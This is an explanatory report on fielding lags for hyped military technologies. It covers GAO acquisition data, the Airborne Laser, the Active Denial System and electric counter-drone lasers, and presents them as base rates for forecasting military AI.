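# How long hyped defense technologies take to reach the field: base rates and what they imply for military AI

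## What counts as fielding, and how a lag is measured

New weapons usually work in a test long before soldiers can take them to war. After a laser shoots down a drone or an electromagnetic gun fires a shell, officials announce that troops will have the weapon within a few years. Fielding it may take a few years or several decades, and some of these weapons never arrive. The fielding lag is the time from the first successful demonstration to the first military unit equipped to fight with the system.

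Officials' dates matter because the military commits money based on them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, explained in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) that the Department of Defense has to secure long-range funding for a weapon before anyone fully understands the case for building it, and that programs then pass their early reviews on incomplete knowledge and overly optimistic assumptions. When a new weapon is late, the armed services keep paying for the old equipment. The Air Force, for example, has had to keep flying 40- or 50-year-old KC-135 tankers because their replacement is late. In April 2026 the Space Force gave up on OCX, a new ground control system for the GPS satellites, after more than 13 years and $7 billion. Satellites already in orbit have some advanced functions that the military cannot fully use without it.

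Forecasters depend on the same dates. To estimate when armies will rely on AI, they have to decide how much to trust an official's promise of "within three years," and the best evidence is how earlier promises of that kind turned out.

### From the laboratory to the unit

An American weapon normally begins as a research project, followed by a demonstration and then a prototype closer to something a soldier could use. If one of the armed services wants the weapon, it sets up a program of record, which has its own budget line and a commitment to buy the result. Large programs then face three formal reviews, described in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025). Milestone A starts technology development, milestone B starts development of the complete system, and milestone C starts production. Once some units have received the weapon and can operate and maintain it, the service declares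 "initial operational capability", the usual official marker that a weapon has reached the field.

In its defense authorization act for 2016, Congress ordered a faster acquisition route, now called the middle-tier pathway, which has two branches. A rapid prototyping program aims to produce, within five years, a prototype that works in operational conditions and leaves troops with something usable. A rapid fielding program uses proven technology, starts production within six months and completes fielding within five years. Both skip much of the paperwork required on the ordinary route.

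A military can produce a system without fielding it. Since 2018 the US Army has been trying to give its infantry an augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System. According to GAO, the program produced nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions. They fell short of what soldiers needed and are going into storage.

### Readiness levels and the valley of death

Engineers grade the maturity of a technology on a nine-step scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs). The definitions in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) come to this:

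| Level | What the developers have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | They have observed the basic principles |
| 2 | They have proposed a practical use, still speculative |
| 3 | Laboratory work supports the critical function |
| 4 | The basic components work together on a laboratory bench |
| 5 | The components work together in a realistic simulated setting |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment, such as a high-fidelity laboratory |
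| 7 | A prototype close to the final system works in operational surroundings, such as an aircraft or a vehicle |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its qualification tests |
| 9 | The finished system has worked under mission conditions |

GAO treats a technology as mature at level 7, but accepts level 6 for satellites because few developers can test in space before launch. The levels apply to single technologies, so a weapon that depends on five new ones is about as ready as the least mature of them. A technology can reach level 9 before it is fielded, since one finished system can be proven to work before any unit owns a set.

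The grades also depend on who awards them. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines* describes a case from the 2026 assessment involving a new short-range air defense missile for the Army. The program office checked the critical technologies itself and found some less mature than the contractors, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, had reported. Officials could not say for certain why, but suggested that the contractors had read the definitions more loosely. Small differences in grade matter because GAO has found that moving up a single level can take several years and gets harder near the top.

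Many technologies stall around the middle of the scale for reasons that have little to do with engineering. One part of the defense budget pays for research, development and testing, and another pays for buying equipment. A laboratory can build a prototype that performs well in tests and find that no service has set aside money to buy it. This gap is known in the defense business as the valley of death. Milestone B slows the move from prototype to purchase, because a program must be fully funded in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan to pass it. GAO found in 2026 that the costliest middle-tier programs largely use the pathway to finish developing immature technology, because they have no other way to get it ready for a program of record to take over.

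### The measures

A *demonstration* is the first public test in which a system does its central job, such as destroying a target of the intended kind. If a laser is meant to stop missiles, burning a hole in a fixed steel plate does not count. Secret tests may have come earlier, in which case the true lag was longer than the public record shows.

*First deployment* means that a regular force used a single system or a prototype outside testing, even briefly. It is easily mistaken for fielding. *Fielding* means that a regular unit has a full set of the equipment, with ammunition, and is allowed to use it in operations. *Fielding at scale* means that production is continuing and either several units are equipped or dozens of systems are in service.

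Fielding in this sense is close to initial operational capability, but the services set their own conditions for declaring it. Some programs count the first equipped unit, as GAO notes, and others count the arrival of a required number of assets. The KC-46 tanker program declared initial capability in October 2024 but, as of GAO's 2026 assessment, had still not reached its own "required assets available" milestone.

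The *lag* is the time from demonstration to fielding unless a writer names other points, and the choice of points can change the result fivefold. In an invented example, engineers shoot down a drone with a laser in 2005. The Army starts a program in 2011, sends one prototype overseas in 2014 and equips a full battery in 2020. The lag is 3 years from program start to first deployment, 9 from program start to fielding, and 15 from demonstration to fielding. An enthusiast could accurately cite the first figure and a sceptic the last. The time from demonstration to first deployment is also 9 years, so two writers can give the same number while measuring different periods.

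The *slip ratio* is the time a program took divided by the time promised, both counted from the date of the promise. Suppose the laser's manager said in 2011 that the Army would have its battery in 2016, and it arrived in 2020. He promised five years and it took nine, a ratio of 1.8. If his successor said in 2017 that it would arrive in 2018, she promised one year and it took three. Her ratio is 3, though her estimate was off by only two years, compared with his four. A small delay produces a large ratio when the promised time is short, and rounding to whole calendar years makes this worse, so the ratio should appear with the number of years. Even a program that takes 15 years has a ratio of 1 if its managers said at the start that it would take that long.

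### Unfinished programs and chosen cases

For a technology that has not yet been fielded, we know only the minimum lag. If engineers demonstrated a weapon in 2010 and no unit had it in late 2026, its lag is more than 16 years. Such a technology is an *open case*, which statisticians call censored.

Leaving out technologies that were cancelled or are still in development makes lags look short. Imagine five technologies, of which three reached the field after 4, 6 and 8 years, one was cancelled after 16, and one is still in development after 20. The three that were fielded average 6 years. Counting the other two at 16 and 20 years raises the average to 10.8, which is still too low because it treats both as if they had been fielded at that point. The median is a better measure, because it is 8 years whatever happens to those two. Statisticians have a fuller calculation for data that mix finished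 and unfinished cases, and a comparison of real lags needs it.

Cancelled programs are the easiest to overlook because they have no fielding date. GAO lists the M-10 Booker, an Army armored vehicle cancelled after more than seven years in development, and OCX, cancelled after 13. A table of completed programs would omit both. However, a technology may outlast its program. The Army's headset program failed, but the Army plans to follow it with a new prototyping effort called Soldier Borne Mission Command, so soldier-worn augmented reality could still be fielded.

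A list of hyped technologies has the opposite fault, because it includes too many late ones. Writers remember the laser and the railgun as hyped partly because they were late, while a weapon that arrived on time soon counts as ordinary equipment. Suppose officials promise 100 technologies within ten years, and 60 arrive late or never. If writers later recall three-quarters of those 60 and one in ten of the 40 that arrived on time, their list will hold 45 late cases and 4 on-time ones. The share of late technologies would then appear to be 92 percent, when it was actually 60 percent.

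This matters for anyone who wants a *base rate*, meaning how often or how fast an outcome occurred in a *reference class*, a set of comparable past cases. Choosing the cases by what people knew on the day of the demonstration, before the outcome was known, would avoid the problem, but few collections of weapon programs were built that way. Adding fast cases such as stealth aircraft and the armed Predator drone shows that short lags happen, but not how common they are, because somebody picked those cases for their speed. The two biases push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

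### How long an ordinary program takes

Programs that were not selected for hype give a steadier baseline. GAO's July 2026 assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programs. Of these, 75 are major defense acquisition programs, the legal category for projects expected to cost more than $1 billion in research or $4.5 billion in procurement. These 75 are expected to take an average of just over 12 years from program start to initial capability. The 2025 edition put the average at almost 12 years, 18 months more than the year before. On December 3, 2026, GAO repeated the 12-year average in another report, also called *Weapon Systems Acquisition*.

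The 12 years are the whole time from a program's start to its first capability, so a program that planned for 12 years and took 12 is on time. Some journalists have mistaken the figure for a delay. The mistake appears in the headline of Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026), although the article quotes GAO correctly. The delays themselves are shorter. The same article gives one of two and a half years for the first capability of the MQ-25, a drone that will fly from aircraft carriers. Most programs are delayed, however. In *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, a summary of the 2025 edition by the GAO official who manages these reviews, Carson (2026) counted 30 major programs that had yet to reach initial capability. Of those, 24 had moved the date back since their first full estimate.

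The 12-year average also combines actual and planned dates. GAO counts the months to the "planned or actual" date of initial capability because many programs in the portfolio are unfinished, and leaving them out would introduce the bias just described. The 43 programs that had reached initial capability took 132 months on average, or 11 years. Another 17 were expected to take 149 months on average, about 12 years and 5 months. The remaining 15 had no date or a classified one. Pooling the 60 programs with dates gives an average of about 137 months, roughly 11 years and 5 months. The published figure of "just over 12 years" is closer to the average for unfinished programs than to the average for those that had reached initial capability.

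Those planned times are probably too short, and GAO expects the average to rise. It left out six programs that had not yet set a new date for initial capability, most of them because of extensive delays. It also found eight programs that had postponed earlier steps, such as operational testing, without officially moving their initial capability date by more than a year.

GAO's figures are an imperfect comparison for the lag of a laser or a hypersonic missile. GAO measures from program start, so the hypothetical laser would appear in its table at 9 years, not 15. Its portfolio also includes many programs for submarines, destroyers and new engines for old bombers, and it excludes classified programs and the Missile Defense Agency's system. Even so, if an ordinary program takes 11 or 12 years from its official start, a 15-year lag from demonstration does not prove that a hyped weapon did worse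 than an unhyped one.

The middle-tier pathway was supposed to break this pattern, but so far it mostly has not. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programs that GAO examined entered it with immature technologies, at readiness level 6 or lower and in some cases at 3 or 4. Eleven programs began without identifying their critical technologies. One of these, the Army's XM30 infantry vehicle, identified them seven years after it joined the pathway, and several turned out to be immature. Only one of the four programs that entered as rapid fielding efforts has moved fully into production. "This is why we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster," Shelby Oakley, the GAO director who oversees the reviews, said in Army Times.

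GAO's counterexample is the F-15EX fighter, which entered the pathway with every critical technology at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. The F-15 first flew in 1972, so this is better evidence that the pathway suits equipment that needs little development than that it speeds up new equipment. In July 2026 GAO recommended that fast-track programs start only with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed. The B-52 bomber's engine replacement began on the five-year pathway and is now expected to deliver its first capability 14 years after it started.

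## The Airborne Laser and the Active Denial System

The Airborne Laser and the Active Denial System are directed-energy weapons, which act on a target with a beam instead of a projectile. In 1996 the Air Force began the Airborne Laser program to shoot down ballistic missiles with a laser in a Boeing 747. It started the program before the technology was mature, a fault GAO also finds in today's fast-track programs. The laser first destroyed a missile in 2010, and the Pentagon cancelled the program the following year. Over the same period the military developed the Active Denial System, which drives people away by heating their skin. The military sent it to Afghanistan in 2010 but brought it back unused.

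### Burning through a rising missile

A ballistic missile is vulnerable in its boost phase, the short period after launch when the engine is still burning. The casing is under pressure, so if heat cracks it, the missile explodes and the warhead falls short, possibly on the country that launched it. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces could attack missiles only near the end of their flight.

GAO's *Theater Missile Defense* (1997) describes how the aircraft would work. It would have 30 to 140 seconds to destroy a missile, from when the missile cleared the clouds until its engine burned out. An infrared sensor would spot the exhaust about two seconds after the missile emerged. One low-power laser would light up the missile's nose so that the aircraft could track it, and a second would measure how the air along the path was distorting light. A mirror that could change shape up to 1,000 times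 a second would then distort the main beam in the opposite way, so that the air corrected it. The main beam would heat a patch about the size of a basketball until the missile's casing broke.

The Airborne Laser's beam came from a chemical oxygen-iodine laser. A chemical reaction produces oxygen in an energized state, the oxygen passes the energy to iodine, and the iodine releases it as infrared light. Such lasers reach megawatts of power, but the aircraft has to carry the chemicals and land for more when they run out.

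The 747 would patrol at 40,000 feet, where the thin air makes thermal blooming matter much less. This problem had defeated earlier lasers on the ground and at sea. A strong beam heats the air it passes through, and the warm air acts as a lens that spreads the beam. Extra power makes the blooming worse. In 1989, a Navy chemical laser hit a supersonic target crossing its field of fire but failed against one flying toward it (Zimet and Mann, *Directed Energy Weapons*, 2009).

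### Fourteen years to the first shootdown

In November 1996 the Air Force gave Boeing, TRW and Lockheed Martin a 77-month contract for an Airborne Laser prototype. According to GAO, the prototype was to shoot down a missile in 2002, three aircraft were to be ready for operations in 2006, and a fleet of seven was to follow in 2008. The Air Force estimated that the whole program, including 20 years of operations, would cost about $11 billion.

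The Airborne Laser's technical challenges were not well understood, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defense at the Speed of Light* quotes an early program director, Colonel Michael Booen, as saying they were "well understood". GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) found that six years into the program, the optics and the devices for steadying the beam were still at readiness level 4, the stage of laboratory testing. The program office rated the laser itself at level 6, but GAO rated it at 4 because engineers had tested only one of its modules, in a laboratory and with substitute parts.

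The Air Force had originally planned for its laboratories to mature the technology first. A retired manager told GAO that the laboratories could not afford it, and the service knew a program office was more likely to win a large budget. So it started an acquisition program and made the program manager responsible for both maturing the technology and developing the weapon. This was a way across the valley of death, but it required the Air Force to set a cost and a fielding date before it knew how hard the engineering would be.

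The table shows how the forecast date for the first shootdown then moved. The first row gives the Air Force's plan as GAO reported it, the second gives the date in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Attack at the Speed of Light* (2002), and the third gives the date in a letter by Congressional Budget Office director Orszag (2007). Where a forecast named only a year or half-year, the calculation uses the middle of that period.

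| Date of forecast | Shootdown expected | Years promised | Years taken | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1997 | 2002 | 4.7 | 12.3 | 2.6 |
| December 2002 | End of 2004 | 2.1 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| May 2007 | Second half of 2009 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

The last forecast was accurate, but it was made when the prototype was nearly complete. The 2002 forecast was the least accurate, although it covered only two years. Engineers had just run a single laser module at 118 percent of its expected power, but they had not yet joined six modules or put them in an aircraft. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the Missile Defense Agency, warned at the time that the date might slip.

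The date for a working fleet slipped faster. By August 2001 it had moved from 2006 to 2010, and the development estimate had grown from $2.5 billion to $3.7 billion. By 2007 the agency planned to develop and test a second prototype until 2018 and to buy seven more aircraft for operational use.

The Missile Defense Agency reported in *Airborne Laser Test Bed Successful in Lethal Intercept Experiment* (2010) that the aircraft destroyed a short-range, liquid-fueled missile off the California coast on February 11, 2010, within two minutes of the missile's launch. It added that the laser had destroyed a solid-fueled missile eight days earlier. By then, according to GAO, the program had cost more than $5 billion and was about seven and a half years behind schedule.

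An hour after the success on February 11, the crew fired at a second missile. The agency announced that the laser "met all its test criteria" and stopped before destroying the target, but GAO reported that the system detected stray laser light and shut itself down too early. Two more attempts failed that autumn. In September faulty software steered the beam off center, and in October a small switch wrongly indicated that a valve was closed, so the laser never fired.

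### Why success did not save it

Defense Secretary Robert Gates had already cancelled the second aircraft and reduced the program to research in spring 2009, at least nine months before the shootdown. In May he told Congress that he knew of nobody in the department who thought it should ever be deployed, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The agency's director, Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, replied the next day that his engineers had solved "the largest fundamental problem" but still had to prove the technology. O'Reilly was talking about whether the laser could destroy a missile, while Gates was talking about whether anyone could use it in a war.

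Gates's main objection was range. The Air Force had asked for a laser that could destroy missiles from at least 500 kilometers. DTN News (2009) reported his estimate that a useful weapon would need 20 to 30 times the power of the laser in the aircraft, and his remark that the coming test would take place at 85 miles, or about 137 kilometers. A beam widens in proportion to the distance it travels, so the area it must heat grows with the square of the distance. Going from 137 to 500 kilometers spreads the same power over about 13 times the area, before accounting for turbulence. Holding the beam on the target for longer helps only a little, because the missile's engine soon burns out.

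The planned production model would not have closed that gap. The prototype had six laser modules and the full design had 14, so if each module gave the same power, the production model would have been a little over twice as powerful. GAO had warned in 1997 that turbulence might be four times stronger than the design allowed for, which would shorten the range further.

The laser's short range forced the aircraft to fly close to the launch site. The original plan was for a war already under way, with the 747s circling about 90 kilometers behind friendly troops and moving forward once American fighters controlled the sky. Gates was thinking of a sudden launch by Iran or North Korea. In Satellite Today's *Gates Open To Buying 44 GMD Interceptors* (2009), he said the aircraft would have to patrol almost entirely inside Iran's borders to counter an Iranian launch, and inside North Korea and China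 to counter a North Korean one. A slow 747 carrying laser chemicals could not survive there unless the air defenses were destroyed first. Philip Coyle, an adviser at the Center for Defense Information, argued in DTN News that an air force that could get so close might as well bomb the missile on the ground.

The aircraft also had to be in the air when a missile was launched. Keeping two on patrol around the clock over one region would have taken a fleet of seven, because crews had to rotate and some aircraft would be under repair. Gates thought it would take about 20. GAO's *Uncertainties Remain Concerning the Airborne Laser's Cost and Military Utility* (2004) added that the fleet would need fighter escorts and a plant near the fighting to store and mix the laser's chemicals.

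Supporters pointed to the low price of a shot, which Satellite Today (2009) put at about $60,000, compared with $500,000 to more than $1 million for an interceptor rocket. But the aircraft accounted for most of the cost. Orszag estimated that finishing development, buying seven aircraft and flying them for 20 years would cost $24 billion to $36 billion in 2008 dollars. His figures imply a purchase price of $1.8 billion to $2.9 billion per aircraft. At that price, Gates's fleet of 20 would have cost $37 billion to $59 billion, excluding operating costs.

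Gates's deputy, William Lynn, still wanted to work on directed energy, but with a laser 10 to 30 times stronger rather than more copies of the prototype. The agency cancelled the program in December 2011 and turned to electric lasers. The aircraft went to a storage yard in Arizona, and the Air Force Test Center's *February 3, 2010* records that the plane had been scrapped by September 2014.

The Airborne Laser has no fielding lag to measure because no unit ever received it. The program took 14 years to reach its demonstration and ended 22 months later. The demonstration date would be earlier if we counted an older Air Force experiment, in which a laser aboard a modified KC-135 destroyed small air-to-air missiles at close range. But GAO reported that the military considered that test insignificant because of the laser's low power and short range.

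### The Active Denial System

The Active Denial System, which had none of these problems with distance, is a truck-sized transmitter that sends out millimeter waves, a kind of radio wave. The waves in a microwave oven are about 12 centimeters long and heat food well below the surface. The system's waves, at 95 gigahertz, are about 3 millimeters long, and the outermost half-millimeter of skin absorbs nearly all of their energy. A person in the beam feels an intense burning and moves away, and the pain stops once he is out of it. The military wanted the system to control crowds and keep people away from a post without shooting them.

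The Air Force developed the Active Denial System in the 2000s under a program that let troops try prototypes of fairly mature technology before any service had committed to buying them. In January 2007 the military showed it to the press at Moody Air Force Base in Georgia, where volunteers stepped into the beam. Zimet and Mann wrote in 2009 that testers had found it safe and effective in extensive preliminary testing. It had a longer range than other non-lethal weapons and cost millions of dollars, whereas a high-power laser would cost hundreds of millions.

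The German physicist Jürgen Altmann pointed out that the Active Denial System's beam could in principle cause second- and third-degree burns. Program officials replied that this could happen only in extreme circumstances. Heavy rain, fog and dust also weaken the beam's millimeter waves. But public fear was the larger obstacle. Zimet and Mann list fears that police would turn the weapon on American crowds, that interrogators would use it for torture, and that it would sterilize people. When *Wired* reported in 2008 that the Army was ordering the trucks, its headline called the weapon a "pain ray" and mentioned a "potential for death". No treaty or American law forbade the system, but the armed forces were reluctant to use a weapon that might look inhumane.

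In March 2008 about 100 people from government, the laboratories, industry and think tanks met at the National Defense University to discuss why directed-energy weapons were not reaching the field. They backed the Active Denial System almost unanimously, and hoped that public education, training and open testing would win it the kind of acceptance the Taser had gained. But a field commander who used it would still have to answer for the photographs and rumors that followed, whatever the tests had shown.

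In 2010 the military sent an Active Denial System to Afghanistan and withdrew it the same summer without using it in any operation, so the system did not reach even first deployment. The military might have found a use for the Airborne Laser if engineers had multiplied its range, but more engineering would have done much less for the Active Denial System, which already worked as its designers intended.

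In May 2009, Zimet and Mann named the Airborne Laser and the Active Denial System as the directed-energy weapons that appeared closest to deployment. Within three years, the military had cancelled the Airborne Laser and withdrawn the Active Denial System.

### Forecasts up to 2012

Other insiders had been much more hopeful. In October 2002 Anthony Tether, the director of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told reporters that a laser of hundreds of kilowatts, small enough for a helicopter, was "probably five or six years away" (*Attack at the Speed of Light*), which meant about 2008. Electric lasers had reached only tens of kilowatts by 2009, according to Zimet and Mann. In March 2017 the Army finished testing one of about 58 kilowatts, but it was meant for a heavy truck (Wilson 2017, *At long last, laser weapons are nearing deployment*).

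The same article made other dated forecasts that also failed. The Army and Israel had built a ground-based chemical laser that shot down 25 rockets in tests, and a mobile version was due in the field in about 2007, but the Pentagon never funded it. The Air Force planned to test a laser on a C-130 transport in flight in 2006, but the aircraft first fired at full power at a ground target in 2009. Counting the Airborne Laser's shootdown, none of the four forecasts came true. All four come from one article written when enthusiasm and budgets were rising, so they probably make insiders look worse than a random sample would.

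In 2001 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that current laser programs were expected to produce fielded weapons within five to twenty years. In December 2007, after the early end of that range had passed, a new task force of the board wrote that "there is not a single directed energy system fielded today". A prototype electric laser had burned out mines and unexploded shells in Afghanistan. The task force also found fewer programs of record than in 2001. The Pentagon had effectively abandoned the space-based laser, ended the ground-based one and dropped plans for a laser on a fighter, while the Airborne Laser's main test had slipped by almost a year every year since 2003. The task force blamed weak demand as well as technology, and saw little reason to expect rapid progress until commanders made such weapons a priority.

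In December 2011, the month the Airborne Laser was cancelled, O'Reilly still said that his agency was "within a few years" of a prototype laser on an uncrewed aircraft. Collina and Davenport reported his forecast in *Airborne Laser Mothballed*, along with the news that the 747 was going into storage. No such uncrewed aircraft appeared in the next few years.

When Frank Kendall was the Pentagon's second-ranking acquisition official, from 2010 to 2012, he told reporters that directed energy was "always five years away, no matter how many years go by". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Five Years is a Very Long Time* records that he said he was only partly joking, because people had been saying the same thing when he worked on missile defense for the Army in the 1980s. His remark is a complaint about forecasts rather than a forecast, so it has no slip ratio. He was still skeptical in 2016. In March,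 engineers at Lockheed Martin said that laser weapons were ready for use, but in September Defense News' *Kendall throws cold water on laser hype* (2016) quoted Kendall, by then in charge of all Pentagon acquisition, as saying that the military was still not at the point where it could decide to put lasers in the force.

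## Electric lasers against drones

By 2016, when Kendall was playing down laser weapons, the military had stopped developing chemical lasers to destroy ballistic missiles and was developing electric ones to destroy drones. Electric lasers are much weaker, but they run on a generator or batteries and fit on a truck. American forces have taken prototypes overseas since 2003. In September 2026 the Army ordered 26 electric lasers for $464.8 million under what it calls its first production contract for a high-energy laser weapon, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards first-ever laser production contract to AV, with $465M value*. The Army expects the first laser in 2027.

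### From chemicals to glass fibers

An electric laser starts with diodes, small chips that turn electricity into light. A diode's beam spreads too quickly to burn a distant target, so engineers shine the light of many diodes into another material, which emits it again as a narrow beam. In a fiber laser, this material is a thin glass thread containing the metal ytterbium. In *The new laser weapons* (2024), Thomas Karr and James Trebes credit the commercial laser industry with developing powerful fiber lasers in the 2000s. They headed the Pentagon's directed-energy work, one after the other, between 2018 and 2022.

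A single fiber with a narrow enough beam produces only about a kilowatt, so a weapon has to combine many fibers. In spectral combining, each fiber emits a slightly different wavelength, and a pair of gratings bends the beams by different amounts so they leave along the same line, like a prism working backwards. In coherent combining, every fiber emits the same wavelength, and a control system keeps the waves in step. Either way, engineers can add power by adding fibers. In 2022 Lockheed Martin built a 300-kilowatt laser by spectral combining, and nLIGHT built one by coherent combining. General Atomics reached the same power with thin sheets of crystal instead of fibers.

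### Burning through a drone

A laser usually destroys a drone by heating one spot until the casing melts. Suppose a 30-kilowatt laser with a mirror 30 centimeters wide fires at a small plastic drone 5 kilometers away. According to Karr and Trebes, the width of the spot is about three times the wavelength, multiplied by the distance and divided by the width of the mirror, which comes to 5 centimeters at a wavelength of 1 micrometer. To burn through 1 centimeter of hard plastic, the beam has to melt about 20 cubic centimeters at 0.7 kilojoules each, or 14 kilojoules. Karr and Trebes roughly double such figures to allow for reflection, escaping heat and losses in the air, which gives 28 kilojoules. The best lasers put about two-thirds of their power into the spot, or 20 kilowatts here, so burning through takes 1.4 seconds.

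At 10 kilometers the spot has four times the area, so the laser needs 5.6 seconds for the same drone. Aluminum needs four times as much energy as plastic, which raises the time to about 22 seconds. The laser must hold its beam on the same few centimeters of a moving target for this entire *dwell time*, and it can attack only one target at a time.

The Army's requirements for its new laser cover a similar range of firing times. According to Laser Wars, a newsletter on military lasers, the weapon must fire 30 one-second shots a minute against a mass drone attack, six nine-second shots a minute against a few drones, and three 17-second shots a minute against hard targets.

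Cooling limits how long a laser can keep firing. Electric lasers turn at least two-thirds of their electricity into heat, so a 30-kilowatt laser has to get rid of at least 60 kilowatts of heat while it fires. The Army wants one minute of firing at full power, followed by a recharge of no more than four minutes. A laser that just met this standard could fire for one minute in every five, although officials often describe lasers as having unlimited magazines.

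Clouds, rain, dust and turbulence also weaken the beam. A mirror like the Airborne Laser's can correct for some of the turbulence, but a laser still needs a fairly clear line of sight. Karr and Trebes answer that guns need one too, and that bad weather also degrades the sensors that guide missiles. But a missile crew can often fire on a cloudy day when a laser crew cannot.

### Cost per shot and cost per system

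A laser shot is cheap. In 2014 the Navy estimated the cost at about $1. AeroVironment, which makes the Army's new laser, says less than $5, and the British government says £10. These figures are plausible because the 1.4-second shot above would use less than 0.04 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth a few cents.

The Army's 2027 budget request included two lasers at $17.4 million apiece. At that price, a laser would pay for itself after shooting down about 18 drones if each shot saved a $1 million missile, or about 350 if each saved a $50,000 interceptor. Maintenance would raise both numbers. A laser saves money only when drones attack within its range and the weather lets it fire.

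Michael Dodd, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for critical technologies, acknowledged in September 2026 that "the cost per system is still high" and blamed small orders (Lawrence, 2026, *After Army commits to Joint Laser Weapon System program by 2028*). He wants the services to buy lasers "by the dozens or hundreds". But a service waiting for the price to fall has little reason to place the first large order.

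### From Zeus to USS Preble

The first electric laser that American troops took to war was Zeus, a 10-kilowatt fiber laser on a Humvee. It appeared in 2003, and soldiers used it in Iraq and Afghanistan to destroy mines, roadside bombs and unexploded shells from up to 300 meters away (Physics Today's *Lasers will shine in future warfare* (2014)). These were easy targets because they do not move, so the crew could hold the beam on them for as long as they needed and wait for dust to clear.

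Drones were harder targets, but by late 2013 lasers could hit them. The Army tested a truck-mounted 10-kilowatt laser in New Mexico against more than 90 mortar rounds and several drones, and the Navy had also defeated drones with early versions of its own laser. In 2014 the Navy put a 30-kilowatt prototype on USS Ponce in the Persian Gulf. The weapon aimed six commercial fiber lasers at the same spot, without using either of the combining methods described above.

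Peter Morrison, who managed the Navy's laser program, forecast in 2014 that prototypes of 100 to 150 kilowatts could be on destroyers or coastal warships in two or three years. He said full-scale deployment could begin as soon as 2020 if all went well, but it has not begun. The Navy's next high-energy laser, the 60-kilowatt HELIOS, went onto the destroyer USS Preble in 2023, six or seven years later than Morrison's forecast for a more powerful one. The Navy did not report success at full power until 2026, according to Laser Wars' *The US Military Wants to Demonstrate Battle-Ready Laser Weapons in 2 Years*. The Navy's 2027 budget request included little money for HELIOS beyond upkeep.

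The Navy has had more success with ODIN, a weaker laser that blinds the sensors on drones and small boats. By early 2024 the Navy had installed it on seven destroyers.

Destroyers lack the electricity for much stronger lasers. In 2019 the admiral in charge of surface warfare, Ron Boxall, said that even the newest ones had no power to spare because their radar took it all. In May 2026 the head of the Navy, Admiral Daryl Caudle, told Congress that future ships would have to provide the power and cooling. Keller (2026), in *The US Navy is full speed ahead on building a laser fleet*, notes that the first of these, a planned battleship, would not arrive before the 2030s. Yet in September Caudle wrote to the fleet that the question was "no longer whether these systems work" but how quickly the Navy could field them (Ceder (2026), in *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights*). How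 quickly it can put high-energy lasers on most of its ships depends on shipbuilding.

### What soldiers found

The Army put its hopes in a 50-kilowatt laser mounted on the Stryker, an eight-wheeled armored vehicle. In 2023 an air defense unit at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, received four of these vehicles, enough for a platoon. The Army sent four to the Middle East in 2024 for soldiers to try in the conditions they were meant for.

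According to Laser Wars, the lasers shed heat poorly and were unreliable when mounted on a vehicle, and the Army judged them "not mature enough" for a program of record. Part of the difficulty was that laser optics do not tolerate dust, and a soldier in the desert has no dust-free workshop to open one in. "We can't get by with the thought of having clean rooms out in combat," retired Lieutenant General Robert Rasch later said. The trials showed that a laser can work on a test range with engineers nearby and still be of little use to a platoon.

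Other laser programs ended or shrank in the same years. The Air Force tested a Raytheon laser for years without creating a program of record, the Marine Corps returned five lasers to Boeing, and the Army cut its 300-kilowatt laser back to a single test system. In 2023 GAO found a common cause: developers had rarely secured a firm agreement with a service to take over the finished weapon. This is another example of the valley of death between development and procurement. The Stryker laser fits this pattern less well because the Army had a unit ready to use it and rejected it for poor performance.

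### LOCUST, the border and the Iran war

AeroVironment's LOCUST is a laser module that is less powerful than the Stryker laser and can sit on the ground or on various vehicles. The Army sent several 20-kilowatt versions overseas in 2022, probably to the Middle East. In September 2025 the company delivered the first two mounted on light trucks (AeroVironment's *AV Delivers First Two Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser Systems to U.S. Army*).

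American officials then used LOCUST on the border with Mexico, where the main difficulty was identifying whose aircraft they were shooting at. In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection borrowed a LOCUST from the Pentagon and mistakenly shot down an object near El Paso. The Federal Aviation Administration temporarily closed the airspace. A few weeks later, soldiers shot down a Customs and Border Protection drone because the agency had not told the military it was flying. After a joint test in March, the agencies agreed that the laser was safe around airliners. In August, the military's border task force shot down three drones that it linked to drug cartels, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards AeroVironment nearly $500M contract for laser weapons*.

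The company counts thousands of drones destroyed on test ranges. The few shootdowns at the border are better evidence of how well regular forces can use a laser, but they involved small numbers of drones, and the operators were not under attack.

The war with Iran in 2026 would have been a more demanding test. American forces struggled against waves of Shahed attack drones and used up large numbers of Patriot and THAAD interceptors. The drones cost Iran tens of thousands of dollars each. Laser advocates mainly cited the war as a reason to buy lasers. John Garrity, who runs AeroVironment's laser business, said American forces "need this capability", which suggests that few had it.

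### The turn to procurement

On March 9, 2026, as Iranian drones were striking targets across the Middle East, Dodd said that the Pentagon planned to field directed-energy weapons at scale within 36 months, or by March 2029. Keller (2026), in *The Pentagon wants to field laser weapons at scale within 3 years*, compared the plan with the old joke that such weapons are always five years away.

In May Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, told senators that the science of laser weapons was "largely done" and that engineering remained. He promised a demonstration in the summer of 2028 as part of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield for the United States. The Stryker laser failed because of engineering problems, so the harder part of the work is still to come.

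In July the Pentagon gave nLIGHT and Lockheed Martin a combined $86 million to begin the Joint Laser Weapon System, with a ceiling of $847 million. It wants prototypes of about 150 kilowatts in shipping containers, then versions of 300 to 500 kilowatts to stop cruise missiles. Cruise missiles are much harder targets than drones because they fly at hundreds of miles an hour and have hardened noses and casings. How effective lasers are against them is an open question, according to Laser Wars' *US Military Awards Joint Laser Weapon System Contracts*. Breaking Defense noted that the announcement gave no date for the prototypes.

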